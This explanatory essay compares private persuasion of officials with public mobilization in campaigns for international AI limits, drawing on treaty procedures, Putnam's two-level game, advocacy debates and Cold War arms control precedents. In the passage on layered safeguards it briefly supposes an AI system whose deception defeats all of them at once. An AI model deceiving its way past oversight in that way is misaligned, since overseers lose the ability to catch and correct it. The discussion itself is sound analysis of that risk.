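# Persuading officials or mobilizing the public in campaigns for international AI cooperation

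## What are the two approaches, and what must an agreement get past?

Campaigns for international cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) try to get governments to agree on common limits, such as a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model or a pause in building the most capable systems. Campaigners believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because nobody can control it, and that no country will hold back for long while its rivals carry on. Most of them are researchers, volunteers or staff of small charities, who cannot sign a treaty themselves and so have to influence the people who can.

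One approach, which campaigners call the inside game, is to privately persuade the officials, advisers, scientists and security staff who shape a government's position. For example, staff of the French Center for AI Safety worked on the questions that AI developers answer under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme begun by the G7 countries, and pressed for a question about whistleblower protection.

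The other approach is public mobilization, or the outside game, which uses protests, petitions, mass letters and election pressure to try to change what leaders can do without losing political support. In May 2024, members of PauseAI, a group that wants a worldwide halt to training the most powerful models, protested in several countries shortly before governments met in Seoul for an AI safety summit.

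A third option, the open statement, falls between the two approaches because it reaches officials and the public at once. It is a public text signed by people whose standing gives it weight. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

People who speak of "inside" and "outside" approaches tend to conflate three distinctions: whether the work is private or public, whether it targets the executive or the legislature, and whether it relies on expertise or on the number of supporters. These distinctions often coincide, but not always. A campaigner who briefs a member of parliament in her office is working privately, but on the legislature. A scientist who testifies before a committee offers expert advice in public. Ten thousand people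 who write to a minister put popular pressure on the executive, though their letters may get no press coverage. Which kind of work is worth doing depends a good deal on who has the power to decide, and that changes as an agreement progresses.

### The four stages

An agreement first has to reach the agenda, which means leaders must think it worth negotiating. Governments then have to sign it, and institutions at home have to accept it. After that, it has to survive when new leaders who had no part in making it take office.

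| Who decides | Agenda | Signature | Acceptance at home | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President and close advisers | President or a delegate | Two-thirds of the Senate, both houses of Congress, or the president alone, depending on the form | In practice, the next president |
| Parliamentary system (United Kingdom) | Prime minister and cabinet | Ministers | Government, unless the House of Commons objects; Parliament if domestic law must change | Usually the government of the day |
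| European Union | Commission and member governments | Council of the EU, on the Commission's proposal | European Parliament consents, then the Council approves | EU institutions and member governments together |
| China | Communist Party leadership | State Council, under the Party leadership | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in form, Party leadership in substance | Party leadership |

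Of the countries compared here, the United States has the most alternatives to its formal treaty process. A US treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and senators can attach conditions that the president must accept before ratifying. But Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress, notes that the United States makes most of its international commitments in other ways. One is the executive agreement, which is binding but doesn't need that two-thirds vote. Congress approves some executive agreements by ordinary legislation, while others rest on an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. The United States can also use non-binding instruments, which create no legal duty, though a government that breaks one may still face political consequences.

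Presidents can make non-binding deals largely on their own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department cited only the president's constitutional authority for every such instrument in its published statements through July 2026, including a multilateral political understanding on the military use of AI. Congress does not have to vote on these instruments, though it must receive the text of significant ones unless they were made under defense or intelligence authorities. A campaigner who has persuaded a few people in the White House could therefore, in principle, get an AI deal through the first three stages without persuading any senators.

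That route runs into trouble at the survival stage. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) recounts how Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Donald Trump took it out, Joe Biden took it back in, and Trump took it out again. Senate approval doesn't reliably prevent withdrawal either. The Senate unanimously approved the underlying UN climate convention in 1992, but in January 2026 Trump announced the country's withdrawal from it without consulting the Senate. The Constitution does not address leaving treaties, and the courts have avoided the question. The legal scholar Harold Koh argues that leaving should require the same approval as joining, but no court has squarely adopted that rule. Congress can try to protect an agreement by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation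 of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes a 2023 law that forbids the president to leave NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. It is uncertain whether such a law would stop a determined president.

In Britain, ministers negotiate and sign treaties, and Parliament has little influence. According to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, the government must lay a treaty before both houses for 21 sitting days. If the House of Lords objects, ministers can explain themselves and ratify anyway. If the House of Commons objects, their explanation starts another 21 days. The Commons could in theory keep objecting forever, but it never has, as The Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties* notes. The procedure does not cover memoranda of understanding. An opinion piece in PoliticsHome, *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*,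 calls the country an international outlier in this, so other parliamentary systems may work differently. In Germany, the legislature must approve important treaties by statute.

Acceptance can take a long time even for a willing party. The EU ratified an AI treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing it. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the EU.) The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) dates the signature to 5 September 2024, the European Parliament's consent to 11 March 2026, and the EU Council's approval to 21 April. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives Parliament's vote as 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions.

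Other agreements have yet to take effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, the EU's. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. The EU joined on behalf of its 27 members, which are not expected to ratify separately, so for now those three must come from outside the Union. Yet the text is fairly mild. It sets out general principles on rights and democracy and excludes activities that protect national security, where a limit on the most powerful systems would be most restrictive.

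An agreement faces fewer obstacles in China than the country's row suggests. The constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, the power to ratify and abandon treaties, but in practice the Communist Party's leadership decides first. No competitive election comes between China signing an agreement and carrying it out, and foreign campaigners have no such election to try to influence.

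### Bargaining at two tables

A leader negotiating an international agreement has to satisfy foreign governments and people at home with the same text. The political scientist Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. The leader faces foreign counterparts at one table and party figures, ministries, interest groups and their own political advisers at the other. A move that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other.

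His main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus, Japan to pursue faster growth and the United States to free its domestic oil prices. In each country a faction inside the government already wanted the policy but was losing the argument. Foreign demands gave that faction enough weight to win, but the demands would have failed without it. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, posed as reluctant to the end while privately favoring the stimulus.

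Putnam's central idea is the win-set, the range of international deals that a government could get accepted at home. Acceptance can take more than a vote in parliament, because generals, trade unions or a hostile public can also block a deal. Neither side can amend the text on its own, so people at home are choosing between this deal and no deal, even if they would prefer a different one.

Suppose that two governments are negotiating a cap on the computing power used to train one AI model. The cap can range from 0 (no large training runs at all) to 100 (no limit). One government is strict and could win public support for any cap up to 60. The other is reluctant and could win public support for any cap of 40 or more. Any cap from 40 to 60 would therefore pass in both countries. Assume for simplicity that the negotiators choose the midpoint, 50.

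| What happens at home | Strict country accepts | Reluctant country accepts | Overlap | Likely cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | up to 60 | 40 or more | 40–60 | 50 |
| Reluctant country's public comes to fear a race | up to 60 | 25 or more | 25–60 | 42.5 |
| Backlash in the reluctant country | up to 60 | 55 or more | 55–60 | 57.5 |
| The backlash grows | up to 60 | 65 or more | none | no deal |
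| Strict country's public hardens | up to 45 | 40 or more | 40–45 | 42.5 |
| It hardens further | up to 35 | 40 or more | none | no deal |

As a government's win-set shrinks, its terms first improve, because its negotiators can truthfully say that they could never get more concessions approved at home. If it shrinks too far, no deal is possible. The caps in the table could mislead campaigners, because success in the reluctant country and a harder line in the strict one both produce a cap of 42.5. But the overlap is 35 points wide in the first case and 5 in the second. If the negotiators misjudge the strict country's limit by ten points, the first deal still passes and the second fails after everyone has signed it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, in which a government means to keep its word but cannot.

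Whether public pressure widens or narrows a win-set depends largely on what people expect to happen without an agreement. People who expect little harm from failure will reject more deals, so a campaign that convinces voters an unlimited race is dangerous widens the win-set. But publicity also draws in people who had ignored the subject, and Putnam thinks these newcomers often worry less about failure. His example is the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, where politicization seems to have left both sides less room to negotiate. This is one reason diplomats value secrecy.

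Unity at home can also narrow the range of deals that can pass. Putnam gives a voting example, applied here to a cap on AI training (deal A) and a licensing scheme (deal B). Suppose 45 percent of people would accept A but prefer no deal to B, another 45 percent would accept B but prefer no deal to A, and 10 percent would accept either. Each deal beats no deal by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can agree to whichever one the other side will sign. Now suppose 90 percent would accept only A, and 10 percent would still accept either. Only A can pass, so a movement that unites the country behind one demand in this way gives its government a clear mandate but only one acceptable deal.

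Leaders can also veto an agreement themselves. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson toured the United States to rally support for the Versailles Treaty. By Putnam's account, perhaps 80 percent of the public and of the Senate would have accepted the treaty with reservations, and the main allies could have accepted those too, but Wilson refused them. Popular support for a deal does influence leaders when refusing it would threaten their hold on office. Discontent over the Vietnam War, for example, affected the terms that American negotiators reached in Paris. Leaders of dictatorships have more freedom to accept a deal, but their diplomats cannot so credibly claim that opinion at home limits what they can concede.

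### What moves opinion, and when

Four terms from political science describe the forces at work in domestic politics. Salience is how much an issue matters to voters when they judge leaders, regardless of which side they take. If someone tells a pollster that AI needs strict limits but votes entirely on the price of food, a politician can safely ignore their opinion on AI. Much of public mobilization is an attempt to raise salience among people who already agree.

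An elite cue is a signal from a trusted leader or party about what position followers should take. Few voters will study a cap on computing power, so many will judge it by who supports and who opposes it. The same proposal can therefore gain or lose support depending on who backs it, and a campaign that allies itself with one party's leaders may repel the other party's voters.

A policy window is a short period, often after a shock, when a change that was politically impossible becomes possible. The political scientist John Kingdon, who popularized the term in the 1980s, stressed that a problem, a workable proposal and a favorable political mood have to come together. Officials in a crisis turn to proposals that already exist, so someone has to write them beforehand, usually out of public view, even when a public outcry opens the window.

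An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and bring them to several governments. If AI researchers advising Washington, London and Beijing all came to believe that a certain capability was too dangerous to build, each government would hear the same warning from people it trusted. Putnam's basic model can't easily account for this influence, because only the chief negotiators in the model connect the domestic and international tables. He concedes that leaving out direct ties between domestic groups in different countries is a considerable simplification, and that it is more misleading when an issue has low political visibility.

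## Why do AI campaigners disagree about which to use?

Most campaigners in this debate have similar goals, and many use both approaches. They disagree about where a small organization with little money should focus its effort, and about whether public campaigns help or hinder those trying to persuade officials in private.

### Two advisers or a whole parliament

Charbel-Raphael (2026), in *The invisible side of AI governance*, draws on his experience running the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) to argue for quiet persuasion. In France, he says, the president's office sets the long-term direction, while the prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the national AI safety institute does and what France puts on the agenda when it chairs the G7. Parliament has less to decide because the European Union has already legislated through its AI Act. He therefore thinks talking to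 the two or three people in the executive who matter is a better use of time than trying to persuade a parliament. Executives also dominate most international forums. The AI Act doesn't cover military AI or models that companies use only internally, so only executive decisions can govern those.

A bad meeting does more harm when there are few people to persuade. Charbel-Raphael uses the word "bazooka" for a campaigner who delivers urgent talking points regardless of what the listener needs. That campaigner can try someone else the next day in a parliament with hundreds of members, but an aggressive pitch can permanently ruin the relationship in an executive where only three or four people matter and all know one another. He advises campaigners to find out what an adviser is working on that month, send a short note about it, and wait until the adviser trusts them enough to ask about the larger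 danger. About 70 percent of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters to a single policymaker. CeSIA also wrote a section of a UNESCO working group's report on red lines for AI, because the draft covered what people must not do with AI but not what AI systems themselves must not do.

He doesn't think this holds everywhere. British prime ministers come from Parliament, and backbenchers there can force a government to act. Even in France, he would give a third of his effort to legislators if he had three times the staff.

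PauseAI's leaders reply that politicians who agree in private often do nothing. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), imagine a member of the European Parliament who is convinced by an excellent briefing. Acting on it would mean fighting an industry her government is courting, and her constituents never write to her about AI, so she returns to the subjects they do write about. PauseAI says it encountered a real example in Brussels in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of that parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support.

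Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares politicians to fund managers. Managers keep their clients if they lose money when everyone else does, but are ruined if they lose it alone, so few will take a position alone, even one they believe in. A visible movement makes politicians less alone in taking a position. On this view, letters from constituents needn't be eloquent, because legislators mainly notice how many people wrote and how much effort they made.

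One politician's remark is weak evidence for a general rule, and a legislator who tells campaigners to come back with more public support may just be declining politely. Da Rui and Fournes were also raising money. But Charbel-Raphael has conceded part of their point, withdrawing a claim in an early draft of his essay that the public had no power. He now points to child safety, which tops government agendas on AI in several countries largely because of public concern, though experts did not rank it first. CeSIA's own poll, which found nine-to-one French support for red lines, lets him tell an adviser that a measure carries no political risk. A poll costs far less than a movement and can reassure a politician who wants to act, but it doesn't show that voters will punish inaction.

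PauseAI's goal is harder to reach than a new clause in a UNESCO report. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for an international pause:

1. a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain support by signing;
2. a consensus among elites that a pause is the responsible choice;
3. enough political will in several major powers that refusing to cooperate looks unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
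5. organizations that can turn a sudden event into political action.

They want PauseAI to supply the mandate, the political will and the readiness for sudden events, and they leave the rest mostly to experts and policy organizations. The political will is probably the hardest part, because it has to exist in China as well as in the West, and PauseAI had no organized presence in Asia when they wrote. They acknowledge that governments agreed on earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. But they argue that governments will need one this time, because companies and states have such strong reasons to press on with AI.

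### What a movement would demand

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, made the case for public advocacy in 2023. Until then, people worried about AI had worked inside the companies or quietly advised governments, because the public would have dismissed the subject as science fiction. She argued that ChatGPT had changed this, and that almost no one was campaigning publicly.

Her model was the animal welfare movement. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, can celebrate an investment by the meat company Tyson Foods while the Humane League attacks Tyson on social media. Companies make concessions to moderate groups partly because they fear groups like the Humane League. She thought public pressure would similarly help the groups that test AI models, which had to worry that companies would refuse them access.

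Elmore thought campaigners should convey what a law should achieve and leave the details to legislators. The slogan "Pause AI" suited this because it was short and hard to misread in a harmful way, and it put the burden on companies to prove that their systems were safe. She worried most that a politician such as Donald Trump would adopt the slogan and his opponents would turn against it. But she expected AI to become a partisan issue whether or not anyone campaigned, and thought a broad coalition was the best protection.

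Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thinks it is a mistake for campaigners to leave the wording of laws to others. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) argues that few people will join a movement over technical accounts of how humans might lose control of AI. He expects that organizers will have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment and big technology companies, and that these grievances will come to dominate the movement because they have more political pull. Politicians can then win the movement's votes with a law that does little to prevent catastrophe.

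He also thinks that movements struggle to change their demands, because members see a change as a betrayal. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, their demand would have been unworkable two years later. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could judge their progress by the number of deaths. AI campaigners lack such a measure, since nobody can count the catastrophes that an AI law has prevented.

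Leicht also fears that a movement would undermine the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. He credits this partly to their belief that public opposition to the ban was genuine. If donors had been paying to organize that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. He would rather see narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

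There is some evidence for the takeover he predicts. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's essay, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. PauseAI has used fear of job losses to introduce people to the subject.

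Its defense is that national chapters have to accept a common charter, and the central body can take away their right to use the name. That may well stop chapters from drifting, but it does nothing to make the movement's demand easier to change. Da Rui and Fournes say they would back a better measure than a pause if one appeared, but also that a movement needs one clear demand. Leicht doubts that thousands of volunteers would follow them to a new one.

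Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First goes further and denies that experts can keep other grievances out. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), he calls Leicht's attitude a kind of "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, that the organized groups that take part will shape the law, and that people who worry about extinction must ally with those groups or see their own concern left out. Leicht admitted to the same outlet that there is a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution to it.

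In his later essay, *Seductive Salience*, Leicht is less hostile to publicity itself. He argues that once voters care strongly about an aspect of AI, policy on it starts to follow their general mood about prices, jobs and billionaires. Public attention can work well for stopping something. The coalition against the federal ban ran from Nashville artists to people who expect AI to kill everyone, and it only had to agree on what it disliked. It began to split over what to do instead. Treaties need precise terms, so he expects progress on them to come from high-level meetings far from public attention.

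Leicht recognizes that this delays the public's say, and says the objection keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives may try to find a solution during their term, after which voters can judge the record. This works if representatives do try, but voters who have barely heard of the issue are unlikely to hold inaction against them.

### What insiders leave unsaid

ControlAI, a campaign group, privately briefs legislators and then asks them to publicly support binding rules. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, writes in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that policy experts wrongly warned him that politicians could not listen to talk of extinction or superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). He says most lawmakers had never heard of these things. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest step, while getting lawmakers' attention, informing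 them and finding something for each of them to do are much harder. By early 2026, 112 British lawmakers had backed the campaign.

A commenter counted only 35 members of the 650-seat House of Commons among the signatories, and guessed that none treated an AI takeover as a leading issue. The signatures are good evidence that politicians can hear about extinction without being scared off, but much weaker evidence that the same politicians would vote for a limit that costs money.

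Alfour has a sharper criticism of insiders, which Charbel-Raphael reports and takes seriously. CeSIA judges its success largely by how often official documents cite its recommendations. But officials tend to cite language they already found acceptable, so a high count may mean that officials have influenced CeSIA rather than the reverse. Charbel-Raphael has described a case consistent with this, in which around ten civil society organizations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for AI red lines, but the submission named no specific risk because they feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own. The UNESCO draft is a counterexample because CeSIA got a neglected subject into an official text, though a section in a report does not commit any government to anything.

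Insiders can also fail without anyone seeing it, a critic who works in French AI policy told Charbel-Raphael. The critic argued that outsiders who blunder in public lose their reputation and may learn something, but a clumsy private briefing draws no criticism and can lose every other organization its access to officials without their knowing why. The critic added that people who want to remain trusted advisers are tempted to avoid awkward subjects. Charbel-Raphael replied that outsiders can check the specific results he claims for CeSIA. Checking those results could confirm its successes but would not reveal its failures.

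The other criticism, which Charbel-Raphael raises himself, is that access to an executive probably ends on election day. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gives the example of Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, an achievement of the inside game that Trump rescinded. But Britain's AI safety institute, set up under Rishi Sunak, continued under the Labour government that replaced his. Insiders' gains are more likely to survive an election if they are built into an institution with staff and a budget than if they depend on a sympathetic minister.

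### What the dispute turns on

The choice between persuading officials and mobilizing the public depends largely on how soon dangerous AI will arrive. The head of PauseAI's British branch cites the British abolitionists as a hopeful precedent, but they formed their committee in 1787 and didn't win a ban on the slave trade until 1807. If superintelligence is a few years away, a movement that takes twenty years would be too late. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that, with ten times the money, PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years, but no AI campaign has yet done so.

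Short timelines don't clearly favor quiet persuasion either. Officials are already in their posts, which helps if they are willing to act. But Charbel-Raphael says that if the United States refuses to engage through 2028, CeSIA will have to defer much of its strategy. Leicht wants to give policymakers a quiet period at least until the next presidential election, but by his own forecast it may be shorter. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview before the November 2026 midterms, he expected politicians to hold back until the results were in and then feel in 2027 that they absolutely had to do something. He also accepts that people who think catastrophe very likely will take any progress they can get, however unreliable.

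Campaigners also disagree about whether small measures add up. Charbel-Raphael complains that outsiders, aiming for a moratorium, neglect modest requests that could pass, such as mandatory incident reporting. Insiders hope that many imperfect safeguards will together be strong. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. But if an AI system's deception defeats all three whenever it defeats one, they fail together one time in ten and are no better than a single safeguard. Charbel-Raphael grants this but still defends the approach, partly because an extra safeguard might catch an AI system misbehaving, which would alarm politicians.

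Campaigners also disagree about how far to trust AI companies. The physicist Max Tegmark divides people who worry about AI into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who don't want to race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to him, calls the division counterproductive, but the division matches a real difference in tactics. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the climate movement had learned not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. Alfour thinks jobs in the companies' safety departments and at the organizations that test their models have drawn away people who could have been warning the public.

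Leicht believes that companies and advocates of regulation can still compromise because they agree on many fundamentals. He warns companies that if they refuse, advocates will turn to populists and the eventual rules will be worse. This makes his position closer to Elmore's than it looks, because the quiet deal he wants depends on companies fearing a public campaign, and they have little reason to fear one unless someone is organizing it.

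### A calculation with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers helps show how these disagreements interact. It follows an agreement through four stages: getting onto the agenda, being signed, being accepted at home and surviving under later leaders. Each number is the chance of passing a stage after passing the earlier ones, so multiplying them gives the chance of passing all four. In the last row, "partisan sorting" means that views on an issue come to follow party membership.

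| Campaign | Agenda | Signature | Acceptance at home | Survival | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet persuasion alone | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.050 |
| Public mobilization alone | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.042 |
| Both together | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.118 |
| Both, with partisan sorting | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.028 |

Quiet persuasion is better at getting an agreement signed, and mobilization is better at making it last. Each approach alone succeeds about one time in twenty. Together they do at least as well at every stage as the better of the two would alone, and the overall chance of success more than doubles. In the last row, limits on AI have become one party's cause. Acceptance falls by half, because a two-thirds vote in the US Senate requires support from both parties, and the agreement is in danger whenever the other party takes office. The overall chance of success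 is then lower than with quiet persuasion alone.

On these numbers, a group that already works quietly should add a public campaign unless it thinks the campaign is more than 75 percent likely to cause sorting. At 75 percent, the expected total is 0.25 × 0.118 + 0.75 × 0.028 = 0.050. The threshold depends heavily on these guesses. If mobilization raised survival only to 0.5 and left acceptance unchanged, the combined total would be 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.074, and the threshold would fall to about 51 percent.

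Elmore's expectation that AI will become partisan anyway supports the opposite conclusion. If partisan sorting happened without any campaign and cut the chances of quiet persuasion in the same proportions, the total for quiet persuasion would drop from 0.050 to 0.012, making the 0.028 in the last row the better result.

The table doesn't account for Leicht's main worry, because a badly designed agreement can pass all four stages. Accounting for it would mean multiplying each total by the chance that the agreement works. The combined campaign would lose its advantage if its agreement were less than about 43 percent as likely to work as one that officials negotiated quietly.

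Evidence can improve some of these guesses more than others. Past arms control and climate agreements are evidence about whether an agreement survives and is accepted at home, because only some had a public movement behind them. The 2023 statements, the protests that followed and the crises of 2026 are evidence about how an issue gets onto the agenda. Polls and experiments can show whether public campaigns divide voters by party. The estimates for signature are the hardest to check because the major powers have not signed a binding limit on training advanced AI, so any estimate has to come from treaties about other dangers.

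## How did earlier campaigns win over officials, and did they need the public?

In four treaties on dangers other than AI, governments gave up something that they or their industries wanted to keep. Campaigners helped bring about each treaty, but some relied on the public much more than others.

| Treaty | Who persuaded whom | What the public was doing | What governments signed | Who stayed out |
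|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Protesters alarmed several governments, and an American editor carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev | Protesting against radioactive fallout | An end to nuclear tests everywhere except underground | France and China |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists, who had access to Soviet leaders | Americans opposed missile sites near their homes | Two missile-defense sites each, later one | All other nuclear powers, since the treaty covered only the superpowers |
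| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Atmospheric scientists persuaded American and United Nations officials | Many Americans had given up spray cans a decade earlier | A 50 percent cut in the main ozone-destroying gases by 1999 | China and India, until the early 1990s |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Charities and the Red Cross persuaded middle-sized powers | Supporting a ban in much of the West | A complete ban on anti-personnel mines | The United States, Russia, China and India |

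### The Pugwash scientists and the ABM Treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) shoots down incoming nuclear missiles. Both superpowers were developing ABMs in the 1960s. American scientists came to think that a shield of ABMs would make war more likely, although many leaders thought building one was an obvious and even humane thing to do. Rani describes the scientists' two reasons in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*. The cheapest way to counter a shield is to build enough missiles to overwhelm it, so shields speed up the arms race. They also give an advantage to whichever side strikes first in a crisis. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles and a shield that can stop 100. The shield hardly matters if all 1,000 arrive. But if one side strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's missiles, its shield can stop the 100 that are fired back.

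*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces these ideas to an American epistemic community that included economists at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, and physicists who advised the president. Its factions disagreed about a good deal but shared opponents. The US government adopted their ideas as the basis for negotiation, and the Soviet government later took them up.

One way to reach Soviet officials was through the Pugwash Conferences, private meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton hosted the first one in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Soviet and American scientists then had almost no other place to discuss nuclear strategy. The meetings cost little. The American branch took in only $21,000 in 1964, according to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019).

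In January of that year, at a conference in Udaipur, India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defense and the arms race. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply skeptical. He was more sympathetic later that year, and two American scientists who knew him credited his informal meetings with Americans. He and his colleagues had connections to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and others in the top leadership. The leadership noticed when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defense at a 1967 conference.

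Soviet policy did change in these years. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000), a collection of declassified American documents, includes a March 1967 briefing in which the American ambassador told NATO allies that Moscow had so far rejected the idea that missile defenses were destabilizing. In November 1969 the chief Soviet negotiator warned that even a thin defense might grow into one that made a first strike possible, and suggested that Moscow might accept a complete ban.

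It is much less certain that the scientists caused this. In *Unarmed Forces*, the main history of these contacts, Evangelista concludes that groups working across borders at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy by bringing information and ideas into a closed society. But there is hardly any record of what the scientists told Soviet leaders, and Kraft (2018) describes historians' knowledge of Pugwash as far from complete.

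Rani thinks two explanations are about equally likely. Soviet leaders may still have hoped for a working shield, in which case they probably needed the scientists' argument before they would give it up. Or their technical advisers may already have told them that no shield would work, in which case they would lose almost nothing by signing a treaty. So the chance that the scientists tipped the Soviet decision is at most about one-half. Adler also lists other motives, including the American lead in technology, a wish for recognized parity with the United States, and the hope of saving money for the civilian economy.

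Quiet persuasion had already failed once in Washington. In 1965, a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee advised against a national shield, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, accepted its main arguments. In 1967, under pressure from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and members of Congress, he announced a shield anyway, after explaining at length why such shields were dangerous.

Then the Army began choosing sites near large cities. Time's *Shelving the Safeguard* describes mothers and scholars marching to shouts of "No bombs in the backyard!" At a congressional hearing in January 1969, published as *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, one speaker listed protests in Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles. Former White House science advisers, who had once made their case in private, now opposed the system openly. That year the Senate split evenly over the system, and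 Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Richard Nixon wanted twelve sites, but by 1970 Congress would pay for only a few, to protect missile silos.

Many of the marchers were objecting to nuclear warheads near their homes, and few were asking for a treaty. But they helped make the missile shield so hard to fund that Nixon had less to lose by bargaining it away. He and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, still tried to get the Soviets to allow more sites, which suggests that they would have built more if Congress had let them. Kissinger also argued, reasonably, against the protesters that a government needs something to trade. Agnew's tie-breaking vote may have helped the negotiators by preserving a program that the United States could trade away, though it was too unpopular to expand.

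The two governments signed the treaty in May 1972, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Its large weakness as a precedent for AI is that both governments gave up a weapon that their own experts doubted. A Kissinger aide warned in January 1970 that critics could accuse the White House of "proceeding with a virtually worthless system." A cap on AI training, by contrast, would restrict systems that work and earn a great deal of money.

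### Fallout and the test ban

Open-air nuclear tests scattered radioactive fallout, which scientists found in milk and in children's teeth. This gave people with no interest in military strategy a reason to care about the tests. In November 1957 the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, launched with a newspaper advertisement written by Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, and signed by 48 prominent Americans. Similar groups formed around the world, and in November 1961 an estimated 50,000 American women joined a one-day strike against the tests.

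Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, finds that protest determined which kind of arms control came first. President Dwight Eisenhower was open to negotiation but preferred his own ideas, such as sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Protests at home and abroad convinced his administration that it had to give priority to a test ban. OpEdNews quotes Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warning Eisenhower that the "political losses" from more tests would outweigh the small military gains. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but testing resumed in 1961.

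Cousins then took up private diplomacy. According to the historian Wittner in *Looking Back*, Pope John XXIII had asked Cousins to see the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about relations with the Vatican. President John F. Kennedy asked Cousins to tell Khrushchev that he sincerely wanted a test ban. Cousins and Khrushchev met for more than three hours in December 1962, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter full of proposals.

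The talks soon stuck on inspections. Khrushchev believed that the Americans would accept two to four a year, and persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to agree to two or three. Kennedy then asked for more. In terms of Putnam's two-level game, Khrushchev had used up influence at home on a deal that the Americans seemed to have withdrawn. Kennedy sent Cousins back in April 1963, and after six hours Khrushchev accepted that the two sides had honestly misunderstood each other, but said the next move was Kennedy's.

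Cousins went home, proposed a speech calling for an end to the Cold War, and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter used. Kennedy delivered the speech at American University in Washington on June 10. Arthur Schlesinger, one of his aides, later wrote that the State Department would never have proposed it. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty on July 25. According to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they needed only twelve days because the treaty left out underground tests, so they no longer had to argue about inspections.

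Cousins helped restore trust, but he did not resolve the dispute that had stopped the talks. Pietrobon (2016) calls his role important and previously overlooked, but small. Wittner gives him more credit and notes that he had influence partly because he led a movement. Cousins may be the best historical example of one person both persuading officials and mobilizing the public.

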